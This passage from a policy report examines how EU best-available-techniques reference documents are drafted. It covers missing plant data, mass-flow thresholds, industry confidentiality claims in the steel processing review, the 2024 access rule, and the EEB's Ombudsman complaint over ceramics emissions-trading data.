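| The plants at 5 and 6 | 2–20 |
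| The plants at 20 and 30 | 2–10 |

The plant emitting 20 mg/Nm³ would have to reduce its emissions under the original range, but not if even one clean plant were missing from the data. With so few plants, the ceiling also rises when two mid-range plants are missing, so a lenient range does not by itself show that anyone withheld data deliberately. If the two dirtiest plants are missing, the ceiling falls to 10. An operator with several plants would therefore gain by reporting its dirtiest plants and leaving out its cleanest. A company with only clean plants might want to report them, since a strict limit would impose costs on its competitors.

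The percentile rule is part of the invented example. A real working group would discuss the ten values, and the result would depend largely on which plants it regarded as using BAT. The legal definition of BAT covers how operators run and maintain their equipment, so the group could exclude the plant at 30 if its operator neglected the filters. It could also keep that plant if its raw material made the gas unusually hard to clean. Members could therefore use the rulebook to argue for a ceiling of either 10 or 30.

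This freedom lets the group correct for missing plants, which a fixed percentile would not. A member who knows about the plant at 2 mg/Nm³ can submit other evidence about it, and the bureau can make its own enquiries. Under the rulebook, evidence from a single installation anywhere in the world can support a claim that a technique is BAT, although the group must then examine carefully whether the rest of the sector could use it. The European Environmental Bureau complains that, in practice, most of the data come from plants in the EU.

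To use these options, however, an NGO must first know that the cleaner plant exists. It must then obtain usable figures before the deadline for new information, because the bureau accepts late submissions only in exceptional circumstances. Finally, it must persuade the group that the result is not peculiar to one plant. The operator could resolve most of these difficulties by filling in the form.

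### The EEB's objection: which stacks have to comply

In July 2021, the EEB criticised the WGC conclusions for using a "vague" method to decide which stacks have to meet the emission levels. The criticism was not about the method for deriving the levels from plant data.

The conclusions set mass flow thresholds, below which the emission level does not apply. A mass flow is the weight of a pollutant that leaves a stack in a given time, calculated by multiplying the pollutant's concentration by the flow of gas. The EEB opposed these thresholds during the negotiations and regretted that the conclusions kept them, even for large sources of volatile organic compounds, which are carbon-based substances that evaporate easily. The production of organic chemicals, polymers and pharmaceuticals emits about 40,000 tonnes of these compounds each year. The working group lowered the threshold for compounds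 that can cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction, but did not remove it.

The EEB feared that operators would divide their emissions between stacks. In another invented example, the threshold is 100 grams an hour and a plant releases 5,000 cubic metres of gas an hour containing 30 mg/Nm³ of a pollutant. Its mass flow is 150 grams an hour, so the emission level applies. If the operator sends half of the gas through a second stack, each releases 75 grams an hour. Both are below the threshold, so the plant can still emit 150 grams an hour in total without meeting the emission level.

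The working group had included a safeguard that counts two stacks as one if they carry similar gases that could, "in the judgement of the competent authority", leave through a common stack. An authority can therefore prevent operators from splitting waste gases between stacks to avoid the limits. The EEB worried that authorities would apply the clause differently. Germany already adds up all the relevant waste gas flows of an installation as if they left through one "virtual stack", and the EEB expected the new standards to reduce emissions there. Countries that assess each stack separately were more likely to let operators avoid the limits.

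Some threshold is defensible, since treating a tiny flow of gas can be expensive and bring little environmental benefit. That does not justify letting each authority choose its own method of calculation, because two identical plants could then face different obligations in different countries, the kind of imbalance BREFs are supposed to limit. The working group could have kept the threshold and required everyone to use the German method.

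Despite its criticisms of the review, the EEB welcomed "significant progress" on diffuse emissions, which make up a large part of the sector's total. The conclusions introduced a management system for preventing, reducing and quantifying these emissions. The EEB would have preferred the conclusions to promote leak-resistant "high integrity" equipment as the main technique against leaks, but they list it as one option among several. According to the EEB, such equipment was already standard in German chemical plants.

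### What a reader of the BREF can check

Under the rulebook, the chapter on techniques should give performance data and operating conditions from well-performing plants that use each technique, and should refer to example plants. The European Commission considered naming plants "very useful" and expected it to cause few confidentiality problems. A reader who finds a plant's name can look for its permit or annual environmental report and compare the figures. If the best performer lies outside the range, the reader can look for the explanation that the rulebook requires.

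The completed questionnaires stay on BATIS, where the public cannot see them. The closing chapter of a BREF should mention important gaps in knowledge, but the rulebook's outline of a BREF has no place for a list of plants that did not return their questionnaires. In the example with the two missing plants, a reader would see eight measurements between 4 and 30 mg/Nm³ and a range of 4–20 that fitted them well, and could not tell from those figures that cleaner plants existed.

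It is also hard to follow how a range developed. The European Commission's *BAT reference documents*, the bureau's online list, offers only the BREF and the BAT conclusions for WGC. For ceramics and for the surface treatment of metals and plastics, both marked as under review, it also offers a draft and the report of the kick-off meeting. Anyone checking whether a chemical limit became looser between the November 2019 draft and the final text would have to find the draft elsewhere.

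The UK government's *Draft Interpretation Guidance and Supporting Information* reports that a national working group agreed on BAT for the same sector with no dissenting positions. The group based its conclusions on the outputs of the EU process, so the British standards do not provide an independent check, and any gap in the European data could affect British permits as well.

### Data that exist whether or not an operator replies

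The most promising alternative to the questionnaire is the yearly compliance report that operators must send to their permit authorities. Because these reports are compulsory, an operator cannot keep a clean plant out of the data by not responding, as it can with the questionnaire. Under the rulebook, working groups are already supposed to reuse data collected for other purposes where they are available. The European Environmental Bureau wants this done systematically. Under its proposal, authorities would calculate the pollution per unit of output at the plants they regulate and publish the national average, the best 10% and the worst performers. The working group could then choose its reference plants from the whole industry.

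The EEB learned how hard these reports can be to obtain when it built a public database of large combustion plants. It chose combustion plants partly because more data exist for them than for other industries, so reports on chemical plants are probably harder to obtain. The EEB's *Industrial Plants Data Viewer (IPDV)* (2020) describes the first version, which held 790 entries with monitoring results and emission limits, and 11,480 permits, reports and other files. This version covered power stations and district heating plants from 2004 to 2018.

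Many authorities told the EEB that they did not hold the continuous air monitoring results that operators should have sent them. The results that authorities did hold were out of date. Authorities have one month to answer a request for such information, or two if it is large or complex, but they rarely met the deadline. German and Polish authorities charged fees, and some British ones sent illegible photocopies. The EEB found that some authorities in Germany and the Netherlands worried more about revealing business information than about public accountability.

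Other countries show that this can be avoided. Italy's environment ministry publishes each large plant's annual report online. The example the EEB examined had a 27-page summary of fuel, operating hours, emissions, water and waste, with detailed monitoring results in spreadsheets. Many Italian reports also include calibration tests of the measuring equipment, so readers can judge the equipment as well as its measurements. Denmark was also helpful, as was Sweden to a lesser extent.

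Croatia publishes some measurements almost as soon as operators make them, but this does not ensure that they are accurate. According to the reported data, one unit of a plant in Zagreb ran for about 5,000 hours in 2019 without emitting any nitrogen oxides, which the EEB found implausible. Someone checking the public website could easily spot a zero like this but would probably miss a figure that was 20% too low.

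Compliance reports solve only part of the problem. They still rely on measurements that the operator makes or commissions, and their contents vary between countries and sometimes within one. They may also contain little about the technique behind a result, which is essential information for determining BAT, according to the rulebook. In the invented example, an authority's report could identify the ten plants and their emissions, but the group would still need the operators to explain why one plant emits 2 mg/Nm³ and another 30.

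The European emissions register is easier to use but less informative, and its figures also come from the operators. Greenpeace could turn the register's yearly totals into concentrations for coal plants, but the same calculation does not work for a chemical site with many processes and stacks. Ten tonnes of solvent might come from one badly controlled stack, twenty well-controlled ones, or leaking valves. The register can help identify sites that deserve attention, but it cannot provide an emission level for a particular technique.

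Chemicals legislation can help earlier, when the working group decides which substances to ask about. *Strengthening chemicals management in Best Available Techniques Reference Documents* (Suhr, Forsius and colleagues, 2021) reported on HAZBREF, an EU-funded project by five organisations from the Baltic Sea region. It found that most BAT conclusions did not deal with hazardous substances systematically. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies must submit information on the substances they make or import. Suhr and colleagues proposed that the bureau use this information, and data gathered under laws on water and persistent pollutants, to identify the relevant substances before the group designs its questionnaire. They also wanted more chemicals experts in the working groups.

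The proposal would make pollutants less likely to escape regulation by being overlooked. But it would not show how much of a pollutant a given stack emits, and companies also supply much of the REACH information. The European Environmental Bureau supports the approach and regards the questionnaire as the wrong tool for identifying hazardous substances, but considers the European Chemicals Agency's database unfit for this use in its present form.

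For some substances, the EEB would go further and let working groups set requirements without emission data. If a national study has established that a substance matters for an industry, as the Flemish BAT centre did for the persistent chemicals known as PFAS, the EEB would have working groups assume that the finding applies throughout the EU. They could then require the most advanced treatment. Operators would no longer benefit from not providing data, but some plants could have to install expensive equipment they do not need.

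The EEB has also sought data from the EU's emissions trading system, which became a matter of dispute in the ceramics review.

### The US rule: a floor from the best 12%

The European Environmental Bureau (EEB) cites the United States as having a stricter way of turning measurements into limits. Under the "maximum achievable control technology" approach, a standard for existing installations must be at least as strict as the average emissions of the best-performing 12%, a minimum called the floor, if there are more than 30 sources. According to the EEB, the US Environmental Protection Agency usually uses stack tests of three one-hour runs each, whereas the European working groups ask for data from past years.

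The difference in stringency is large. The 12% rule applies to more than 30 sources, so the invented example needs ten times as many plants, with ten emitting 2 mg/Nm³, ten emitting 3, and so on up to 30. The best 12 of the 100 plants are the ten at 2 and two of those at 3, which average about 2.2. Without any allowance for variation between tests, no existing plant could have a limit laxer than that. The invented European rule would still give a ceiling of 14.

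A negotiator could argue for a ceiling of 10, 14 or 30 under the EU rulebook, but the US formula leaves much less to discuss once the data have been collected. Even the two plants at 3 mg/Nm³ that helped to set the US floor would exceed it. The formula's weakness is that it takes little account of why plants differ. If the cleanest plants had an easier raw material, the others might be unable to match them with the same equipment.

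The US formula also depends on data from clean plants. If the 20 plants at 2 and 3 mg/Nm³ were missing from the enlarged example, the best 12% of the remaining 80 would all emit 4. The US floor would rise 85%, from about 2.2 to 4, while the invented European ceiling would rise 43%, from 14 to 20. A regulator that adopted the US formula would therefore need an even more reliable way to get figures from the cleanest plants.

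Stack tests would at least provide recent figures and shorten the long delay between measuring a plant's performance and applying the resulting limit. But three hours of testing can miss changes that appear over weeks of production, particularly at a chemical plant that makes different products in batches. Using both kinds of data seems preferable. Annual monitoring reports could identify the best plants and show how their emissions vary, and new tests could confirm the results that determine the range.

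## Steel processing: energy and water data withheld as confidential, and the 2024 rule on access

Outsiders can sometimes check a plant's questionnaire answers about chimney emissions against a compliance report or the European emissions register. Figures for the energy or water a plant uses per tonne of product are much harder to find. In the review of the BREF for ferrous metals processing, steel companies claimed that such figures were confidential.

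Plants in this sector heat, roll, draw and coat steel made at other plants or elsewhere on the same site. A rolling mill burns gas to heat steel slabs until it can shape them, then cools them with water. Later steps use water to rinse off acid. Energy and water use therefore account for much of the sector's environmental impact, and NGOs wanted strict performance levels for both.

### The EEB's account of the final meeting

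The EEB's *How industry polluters hijack negotiations on emission standards* (February 2021) gives the NGO side of the dispute. Steel operators represented by EUROFER, the European steel association, had claimed that data on their plants' energy and water intensity were confidential. The EEB called this a "guise" for hiding the operators' environmental impact, because the working group needed the data to set performance levels.

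The EEB did not report how many operators claimed confidentiality, which items they withheld or what justification they offered. These details matter because a claim covering one unusual production line would be easier to defend than one covering every mill's total energy use.

The EEB also objected that steel industry representatives had spoken for governments. At the final meeting, the main spokespersons for Slovakia and the Czech Republic were an employee of US Steel Košice, US Steel's Slovak subsidiary, and a delegate from the Czech and Slovak steel lobby. The EEB argued that this broke the Commission's rules for expert groups, which it quoted as requiring that "civil servants or public employees" represent each member state. The Commission's 2018 instruction was less strict, so the two governments may have formally complied with it if an official headed each delegation, even if industry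 representatives did the talking.

The two complaints are connected. According to the EEB, other companies had become reluctant to share sensitive information because they feared that competitors were sitting in government delegations. If so, the practice gave operators a good reason to claim confidentiality, since a steelmaker that trusted the environment ministries might still refuse to send its energy figures to a delegation that included a rival's engineer.

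The article includes no response from EUROFER, US Steel Košice or the two governments. The EEB had raised the matter with the Commission and at the Forum meeting of 22 January 2021, where it also proposed a way to handle confidentiality claims. It complained that the Commission had not acted on the governance proposals the EEB had made two years earlier.

The group still set levels despite the data the companies withheld. The BAT conclusions, which the European Commission's list of reference documents dates to November 2022, include ranges for energy and water consumption per tonne. As with the invented chemical plants, readers cannot tell from the ranges alone whether fuller data would have made them stricter.

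In 2024, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) cited the BREF's text on electrification, apparently as a good example of how working groups should word restrictions on the use of a technique.

### What a competitor could learn from energy use per tonne

A rolling mill's energy use per tonne is an environmental statistic, but it also shows part of the mill's costs. Suppose a mill uses 1.5 gigajoules (GJ) of gas to heat each tonne of steel and a competitor uses 1.2. If both pay €10 per GJ, their fuel costs are €15 and €12 per tonne. If they also charge the same price, a competitor that learned the mill's figure would know it could cut its own price by up to €3 a tonne and still have at least as much left after paying for fuel. On a million tonnes a year, the difference is worth €3 million. A large customer could use the same figure to press for a discount.

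A competitor can also use the figure to estimate how much a plant produces. The EU's emissions trading system publishes each installation's yearly carbon dioxide emissions, and burning natural gas releases about 56 kilograms of carbon dioxide per GJ. If the first mill emits 84,000 tonnes a year, all from the gas in its furnaces, it burns 1.5 million GJ of gas. At 1.5 GJ per tonne of steel, it processes a million tonnes a year. The estimate is less exact for a site with several production lines and fuels, but a competitor could probably correct for some of that.

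A competitor could therefore use the energy figure to estimate both costs and production volumes, which can count as secrets even under the 2012 guidance, so the steel companies had a better case than the word "guise" suggests. They also had reason to worry about who would see the data, because many of the people who can read BATIS, the working group's web platform, work for competing companies. A steelmaker that shared recent production data there would be giving it to most of its rivals at once, which it would rarely do elsewhere.

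Sharing data also carries a legal risk. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour between companies that restrict competition. Companies can break it by exchanging recent, company-specific figures on costs or output, even if they have not agreed on a price, because such figures help them predict what a rival will do and avoid competing with it. In its guidance, the European Commission therefore tells working group members to collect information "while respecting competition rules".

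EUROFER's comments on the 2022 proposal to revise the directive made a similar point about the duty to publish permits and company data. *Commission proposal on the revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive* asked that publication protect sensitive data "against the background of competition rules". It also asked that BAT conclusions produced under the old directive stay under the old rules, because working groups had set their levels under the existing guidance. The steel processing conclusions were then nearly complete. An operator that had supplied energy figures for a level with limited legal force could reasonably object if a later law made that level binding.

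Finally, operators do not have to answer the questionnaire. If one review exposes their costs, fewer may answer the next. The most efficient plants have the most to lose because their figures are the most useful to others, and without their data the range would be looser. Data that only the Seville bureau sees might therefore lead to a stricter standard than an open exchange in which the best plants do not take part.

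This last argument is the most persuasive, but it should weaken over time. Once permits contain binding limits on energy and water use, authorities will need the figures to check compliance, and an operator can hardly refuse to give them to its regulator. The competition argument is also narrower than companies sometimes imply. Competition law is a good reason to keep a mill's figures from other steelmakers, but a much weaker reason to keep them from everyone outside the Commission, since environment ministries and NGOs do not compete with steel companies.

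### A company's veto under the 2012 guidance

The steel companies withheld energy and water data that operators were asked to report under the 2012 guidance. Its outline of the questionnaire covers energy use by type of fuel, with heat and electricity shown separately, in kilowatt-hours or megajoules per mass of product or raw material. It also covers the energy a plant recovers and where it loses heat. Operators should distinguish cooling water from process water and report how much water they reuse.

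A company could mark any of these figures as confidential if it said so when submitting them and gave a reason. The bureau would then leave the figure out of the BREF unless it was an important basis for the BAT conclusions and the company specifically authorised its publication. The company also had to check first that publication complied with competition law. The company could therefore block publication of a figure even if it determined a limit that thousands of other plants would have to meet.

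Confidential figures could also stay off BATIS, so the bureau could base a proposal on a measurement that the NGOs and most of the governments had never seen.

Confidentiality also affected dissent, because the data behind a split view had to be available only to the bureau. Under the guidance, a company could support its objection to a strict energy level with figures that its opponents could not see.

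The guidance did not say who should judge the company's reason, by what standard, or what would happen if the reason was poor. It told the working group to discuss confidentiality at the kick-off meeting and again while designing the questionnaire. This was sensible because the group could still choose a less sensitive way to ask for the data. If the group did not settle the matter then, a company could later label its data confidential, and nobody had clear authority to remove the label.

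### Removing the names

The bureau could still use confidential figures in a BREF by combining data from several plants or removing the plants' names. An example with five invented rolling mills shows how each method affects the evidence.

| Mill | Energy used for heating, GJ per tonne | Steel on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | hot |
| B | 1.05 | hot |
| C | 1.40 | cold |
| D | 1.60 | cold |
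| E | 1.90 | cold |

The average is 1.37 GJ. Publishing only that number would protect the companies fairly well, but the working group could hardly use it, because it does not show either end of the range. An average of two mills would not protect the companies. If the published average for Mills C and D were 1.50, the owner of C could calculate that D used 1.60.

If the bureau circulated the five energy figures without names, the group would know that they ranged from 0.90 to 1.90, but not that Mills A and B use so little gas because their steel arrives still hot from a steelworks next door. An NGO might then demand 0.90 from a mill that has to start with cold steel. The owner of Mill E might argue that no mill using cold steel could reach 1.40, and nobody could point out that Mill C, which also starts with cold steel, does.

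The last column would settle both arguments, but it would also identify the mills. People in the industry know which rolling mills stand beside a steelworks, and only two such mills are in the data. In general, the more the group learns about why a plant performs well, the easier it is to recognise the plant. Anonymity is harder to preserve in much of the steel industry, where a few large companies each do something slightly different, than in a sector with hundreds of similar plants.

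Without the names, outsiders also cannot compare a figure with the plant's own reports, so they have to rely on the operator and the bureau.

The group could instead choose a measure that reveals less, such as the share of the fuel's heat that ends up in the steel. A competitor could not use this to calculate a mill's output or its fuel cost per tonne. But the measure would miss some of the waste, because a mill that lets hot slabs cool in the yard before reheating them may burn far more gas than necessary even if its furnace is efficient.

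### Should environmental performance ever be confidential?

The EEB wants the rules to exclude all information about environmental performance from confidential business information, which would avoid most of these difficulties. The exclusion would cover data on individual plants that companies include in their environmental management systems or sustainability reports.

This argument is hard to dispute where a company has already published the figure. It is also persuasive for water, because a competitor would usually learn little about a mill's costs from its water use per tonne, while people who depend on the same river have an obvious interest in knowing it. Steel operators therefore need a better explanation for keeping water data confidential than for keeping energy data confidential.

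The EEB's rule does not resolve the conflict over energy data, because the same number measures both environmental performance and cost, and someone has to decide which matters more. The best argument for disclosure is that other companies have to meet a performance level set in GJ per tonne, so they and the public should be able to see the evidence that it is achievable. The bureau can meet this need by letting enough people without a commercial interest examine the evidence, without giving every mill's figures to every other mill.

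A separate reform could make part of the dispute irrelevant. EEB's *NGO preliminary assessment of the European Commission’s proposal* (2022) welcomed plans for a public emissions portal that would include each plant's use of energy, water and raw materials, along with its production volumes and operating hours. Anyone could then calculate a plant's energy use per tonne from the published figures, so a company could no longer claim that the result was secret.

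Industry has continued to resist publication. Plastics Europe (2025), the plastics producers' association, asked for protection of "sensitive and confidential information" in its comments on plans to simplify environmental law, and raised concerns about factory security. Security is a stronger reason to withhold a site plan or the location of a storage tank than to withhold a yearly figure for energy use.

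### Access after signing a non-disclosure agreement

Directive (EU) 2024/1785 amended Article 13 of the Industrial Emissions Directive to let people outside the Commission read confidential data without the data becoming public. The amended article appears to provide two levels of access. Public employees who represent a member state or an EU agency may see the data after signing a confidentiality and non-disclosure agreement. Other participants normally receive a version that does not identify the operator or the plant. If that version is not enough for an effective exchange of information on best available techniques (BAT), representatives of NGOs and industry associations may see the original data after signing the same kind of agreement.

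Recipients may use the data only to draw up or review the BREF, and competition law still applies. An NGO could not quote a mill's energy figure in a campaign or use it to challenge the mill's permit.

The 2024 rule would have excluded the US Steel Košice employee in the steel dispute from the first level of access, because speaking for Slovakia does not make someone a public employee. Other steelmakers could then have submitted their figures with less fear that a government delegation would pass them to a competitor. That protection depends on somebody checking who employs each delegate, which Greenpeace had to do itself in the power plant group.

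The second level offers less protection against competitors. EUROFER is an industry association, and the people who represent such associations in working groups may work for their member companies. If one of them signs the agreement, that person will still know a rival's data back at work, and only a promise prevents the employer from benefiting from it. The bureau could require associations to send their own staff instead, and competition law might oblige it to.

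The rule could strengthen NGOs' arguments at the final meeting. A delegate who had seen the complete table of rolling mills could reply to the owner of Mill E that a mill using cold steel already achieves 1.40, and could tell the bureau that a proposed ceiling of 1.90 reflects a single poor performer. Without the table, the delegate could say only that the ceiling seemed high.

Using the data afterwards would be harder. Split views are published in the BREF, so an NGO could not include the confidential evidence for its dissent. It would have to write something like "data available to the bureau show that a stricter level is achievable" and hope that the Forum and the governments believed it. Officials who had signed the agreement could check the claim, but the public could not.

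NGOs may also hesitate to sign. A delegate who learns a figure in confidence and later finds it in a public document might have to prove where it came from before using it. A small organisation could face a claim for damages that it cannot afford to defend. It would help if the agreement excluded information that is already public or that the NGO obtains independently, as commercial contracts commonly do.

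### Who decides whether a claim is justified

The EEB's view of the reform became less favourable as the law took shape. In April 2022, the EEB wrote that confidentiality claims "often hamper the processes" and welcomed the proposed change to Article 13. It considered an equal footing for NGOs and member states essential, and wanted the law to link confidentiality to EU competition law rather than to the looser idea of "commercially sensitive information".

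That distinction would matter in practice because almost any figure is commercially sensitive if the term only means that a company would prefer not to disclose it. A test based on competition law would require the company to explain how rivals could use the figure to compete less vigorously. The company could probably do so for a particular mill's energy use in the past year, but it would struggle to do so for a plant's water use five years ago.

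By February 2024, the text was almost final, but the European Environmental Bureau (EEB) called it only a first attempt. It objected to the missing definition and to the lack of a procedure for validating claims and handling the data afterwards. The EEB was particularly concerned about cases in which anonymised data would be inadequate, and asked for the guidance to include at least a shortlist of the kinds of information that could qualify.

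Both objections are justified. The new rule determines who may read a figure that a company has called confidential, but it leaves the company free to apply the label. Someone must also decide when anonymised data no longer allow an "effective exchange". In the rolling mill example, an NGO would say that this happens once the group needs to know which mills start with hot steel. The mills' owners would say that the bureau can explain the difference in a sentence without showing anyone the table. The outcome would probably depend on the bureau, which chairs the meeting and relies on the owners to answer its next questionnaire.

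The lack of a procedure is more damaging than the lack of a definition, because any definition broad enough for chemicals, steel and ceramics would leave room for argument about energy use per tonne. A procedure could be fairly simple. The company would have to claim confidentiality for each figure separately and identify the harm that disclosure would cause. The bureau would check whether the figure was already public and give a written decision within, say, four weeks. If the bureau rejected the claim, the company would have a short period to object before the data went onto BATIS.

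The rule gives officials and NGOs access to confidential information in the exchange, but it does not oblige a mill to provide any. If strict checks on confidentiality led companies to leave the energy section blank, the working group could have less evidence than before. The EEB's proposal to use compulsory compliance reports would therefore have to accompany the rule.

### The new guidance and the first reviews under the rule

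Lawmakers left the details to the revised guidance. According to Europalov, the draft's stronger confidentiality rules are in section 5.3, which gave companies their veto over publication. Europalov's summary does not describe the changes, so it does not show whether the draft contains the EEB's shortlist or names anyone to judge confidentiality claims.

In July 2026, the member state committee approved the draft guidance and, on the same day, operating rules for large pig and poultry farms. The Commission has since adopted the farm rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032*. EU-BRITE's news page has reported the committee's vote on the guidance but not its adoption. Until the new guidance applies, working groups work under a 2024 law that provides for signed access and a 2012 procedure written before such access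 existed.

The law may also change, because the Commission proposed simplifying the rules on industrial emissions in December 2025. A paper from the Council of the EU records that 16 member states had sent comments or questions. All supported simplification but wanted to maintain environmental protection. Their suggestions included further amendments to the articles on environmental management systems, setting limits within the BAT range, and penalties. According to the paper, governments should still meet the deadline for the 2024 directive, since nobody could predict the outcome of the negotiations.

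The ceramics review produced the first conclusions under the revised directive, but it is a poor test of the access rule. Its kick-off meeting was in February 2021 and its first draft appeared in August 2023, a year before the revised directive took effect, so the operators had answered the main questionnaire under the old arrangements.

The review of surface treatment of metals and plastics also began before the directive changed, but its participants were still examining data in 2026. From 24 to 26 March, EU-BRITE held a workshop where governments, NGOs and industry associations discussed emissions and the consumption of energy and water, the kinds of data that caused the dispute over steel. EU-BRITE's short news item about the workshop does not mention any confidentiality agreements, but news items rarely include such detail.

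The reviews of battery factories and of iron and steel will be better tests of the 2024 rule on access because both groups started work in 2026. The iron and steel review covers coke ovens, the sintering of ore, and the production and casting of iron and steel. It is due to run until 2030, according to EEB (2026), and the bureau has invited members to submit information early. The group can therefore agree on the energy and water questions, and on who will sign a confidentiality agreement, before any steelmaker fills in a questionnaire, whereas the steel processing group was still arguing about access to the data at its final meeting.

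## Ceramics: the plant data the Commission refused to release

When the review of the ceramics BREF began, NGOs did not yet have signed access to confidential plant data. The EEB, by its own account the only NGO taking part, instead used the public's right of access to EU documents to request plant data that the Commission already held for running the EU's emissions trading system. The Commission refused. The EEB then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave but cannot give them orders.

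### What the EEB asked for

Companies in the emissions trading system must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit. Ceramics makers and many other manufacturers receive some of these allowances free. The Commission calculates the number using a benchmark for each product, whose starting point is the average performance of the most efficient 10% of installations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*, national governments notify the Commission of their installations and the free allowances each should receive. The notifications in this case also contained each installation's production, energy use and CO2 emissions for 2014 to 2018.

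Operators can leave a BREF questionnaire unanswered but cannot opt out of emissions trading, so the EEB could have used the notifications to look for efficient plants missing from the working group's data. It could also have compared the other plants' notifications with their questionnaires. Matching figures would not have proved the data correct, since operators supply both sets, but the EEB could have asked about specific discrepancies.

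On 23 November 2021, the EEB asked the Commission's climate department for each plant's energy use and greenhouse gas emissions per tonne of product, with emissions from fuel and from clay shown separately. The EEB also asked for the costs and benefits of techniques for cutting carbon, the list of installations behind the "best 10%" benchmark, and related exchanges with governments and industry. The Commission later quoted the request in full.

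| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2021 | The EEB requests the data |
| 16 February 2022 | The climate department identifies 24 documents and releases one |
| 9 March 2022 | The EEB asks the Commission to reconsider |
| 10 August 2022 | The Commission confirms its refusal and identifies a 25th document, which it also withholds |
| 8 November 2022 | The EEB complains to the Ombudsman |
| 15 November 2022 | The Ombudsman opens an inquiry and asks to see the withheld documents |
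| 5 May 2023 | The Ombudsman proposes that the Commission reconsider |
| 19 December 2023 | The Ombudsman finds maladministration |

The Commission released one document, a private stakeholder's position paper on the benchmarks. It withheld 23 national notifications and a spreadsheet listing the most efficient 10% of installations for four products: facing bricks, pavers, roof tiles and the spray-dried powder used to make tiles.

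Even if the EEB had received everything it requested, its information would have been incomplete. Large parts of the notifications concerned other industries and fell outside the request. The list of the best installations left out much of the ceramics sector, since the BREF also covers tableware, sanitaryware, clay pipes, heat-resistant products and abrasives, according to the European Commission's *Ceramic Manufacturing Industry*. The list also ranked installations by carbon efficiency, which differs from energy efficiency because a kiln that burns biogas can have low reported emissions and still waste heat.

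### When an EU institution may refuse

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to see EU documents, subject to exceptions, including one for companies' commercial interests. An institution that relies on this exception must show that disclosure would cause specific, reasonably foreseeable harm. Even then, it must release the document if an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

A second law, the Aarhus Regulation, makes it harder for EU institutions to withhold environmental information. It applies the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on access to environmental information and public participation, to those institutions. They must interpret the exceptions more strictly for environmental information and take account of the public interest in disclosure, but they can still refuse. If the information "relates to emissions into the environment", the law deems the public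 interest to override commercial interests, however great the harm to the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 128/16* (2016) summarised two judgments about pesticides in which the Court held that business confidentiality cannot prevent the disclosure of such information.

The Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, therefore had to consider up to three questions about each kind of data:

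1. Would disclosure harm the companies' commercial interests? If not, the Commission had to release the data.
2. Did the data relate to emissions into the environment? If so, the Commission had to release them despite the harm.
3. If the data were environmental but did not relate to emissions, did a specific public interest outweigh the harm?

The EEB lost on the first question, whether the data were commercially sensitive. It had argued that they were not, because disclosure would affect all installations equally. O'Reilly's staff inspected the documents and found very detailed figures for named installations, including their energy use and CO2 emissions per tonne of product. O'Reilly accepted in the European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the European Commission's refusal* (2023) that competitors could use these figures to draw conclusions about a company's production process,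 costs and competitive position.

The EEB also pointed out that some of the data were more than five years old. EU courts presume that data this old are no longer confidential, but an institution can rebut the presumption. The Commission replied that the 2014 to 2018 figures still determined the free allowances for 2021 to 2025, and O'Reilly accepted this. That period has ended, so the Commission would need a different reason to refuse the same data today.

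The EEB had offered to sign an agreement not to pass the documents on. O'Reilly agreed with the Commission that such a promise would have no legal force, because a document released under Regulation 1049/2001 becomes available to everyone. It also made no difference that the EEB was not a competitor, since releasing a brickworks' figures to the EEB would make them available to the brickworks' competitors too.

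### CO2 per site, per product and per tonne

The second question depended on how one divided a plant's emissions among its products. Suppose a plant emits 20,000 tonnes of CO2 a year and makes 80,000 tonnes of roof tiles and 50,000 tonnes of facing bricks. Under the emissions trading rules, the whole plant is an installation and each product line is a "sub-installation". If the operator attributes 12,000 tonnes of CO2 to the tiles and 8,000 to the bricks, emissions are 0.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of tiles and 0.16 per tonne of bricks.

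| Figure | The invented works | The Commission's view | O'Reilly's view in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 per installation | 20,000 tonnes | Emissions data, but already public | Emissions data, to be released again on request |
| CO2 per sub-installation | 12,000 and 8,000 tonnes | A theoretical split, not emissions data | Emissions data, to be released |
| CO2 per tonne of product | 0.15 and 0.16 tonnes | Confidential | Not emissions data, but the public interest in release is greater |

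The Commission relied on an earlier dispute about the same kind of benchmark. Rogesa, a German iron producer, had asked how the Commission identified the most efficient 10% of steel installations, and the Commission refused in September 2013. The General Court dismissed the company's challenge in *Rogesa v Commission* (2018). The documents in dispute were graphs of CO2 emissions per tonne of product. The court held that such figures reveal a plant's carbon efficiency and competitive position. It also held that they do not relate to emissions into the environment, because the public cannot tell from them how much a plant actually releases. A plant that emits 0.15 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of tiles could release 150 tonnes a year or 150,000, depending on its output.

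Rogesa's graphs were anonymous and much less detailed than the ceramics documents, so the commercial argument for secrecy was stronger in the EEB's case. But the Commission later gave Rogesa the graphs even though it had won. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2022), the letter that opened the ceramics inquiry, asked the Commission why. The Commission provided more information about Rogesa's earlier request, but O'Reilly's published findings do not include its reasons.

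Both sides accepted that the total for each installation was emissions data. The European Commission saw no point in releasing it because it was already in a public register. O'Reilly had suggested in May 2023 that the register might combine several installations owned by one company, but the Commission clarified that each published total covers a single production site. She still held that the Commission could not refuse a document just because the same figures were available elsewhere, citing the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. The EEB won in principle, but a second copy of public figures would have given it no new data.

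O'Reilly changed her mind about the sub-installation figures. In May she had listed the "attribution of emissions at sub-installation level" among the data that did not tell the public about actual or foreseeable emissions. The Commission quoted this in its reply and explained how operators divide up an installation's emissions so that the Commission can apply the right benchmark to each part. It called the result a "theoretical split" of the real emissions. But the explanation led O'Reilly to conclude in December that the documents contained estimates, in tonnes per year, of what each product line releases, and that such figures were at least foreseeable emissions.

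The Commission's argument is reasonable for a plant that fires tiles and bricks in the same kiln, because no chimney carries only the emissions from tiles. The Commission's guidance also says that the boundaries of a sub-installation need not follow the physical equipment. The argument is much weaker for a plant with a separate kiln for each product. In both cases, the Commission used the figures to decide how many free allowances a company received, and EU rules require them to be as accurate as possible. If the figures were too theoretical to inform the public about emissions, it is hard to see why they were good enough for allocating allowances.

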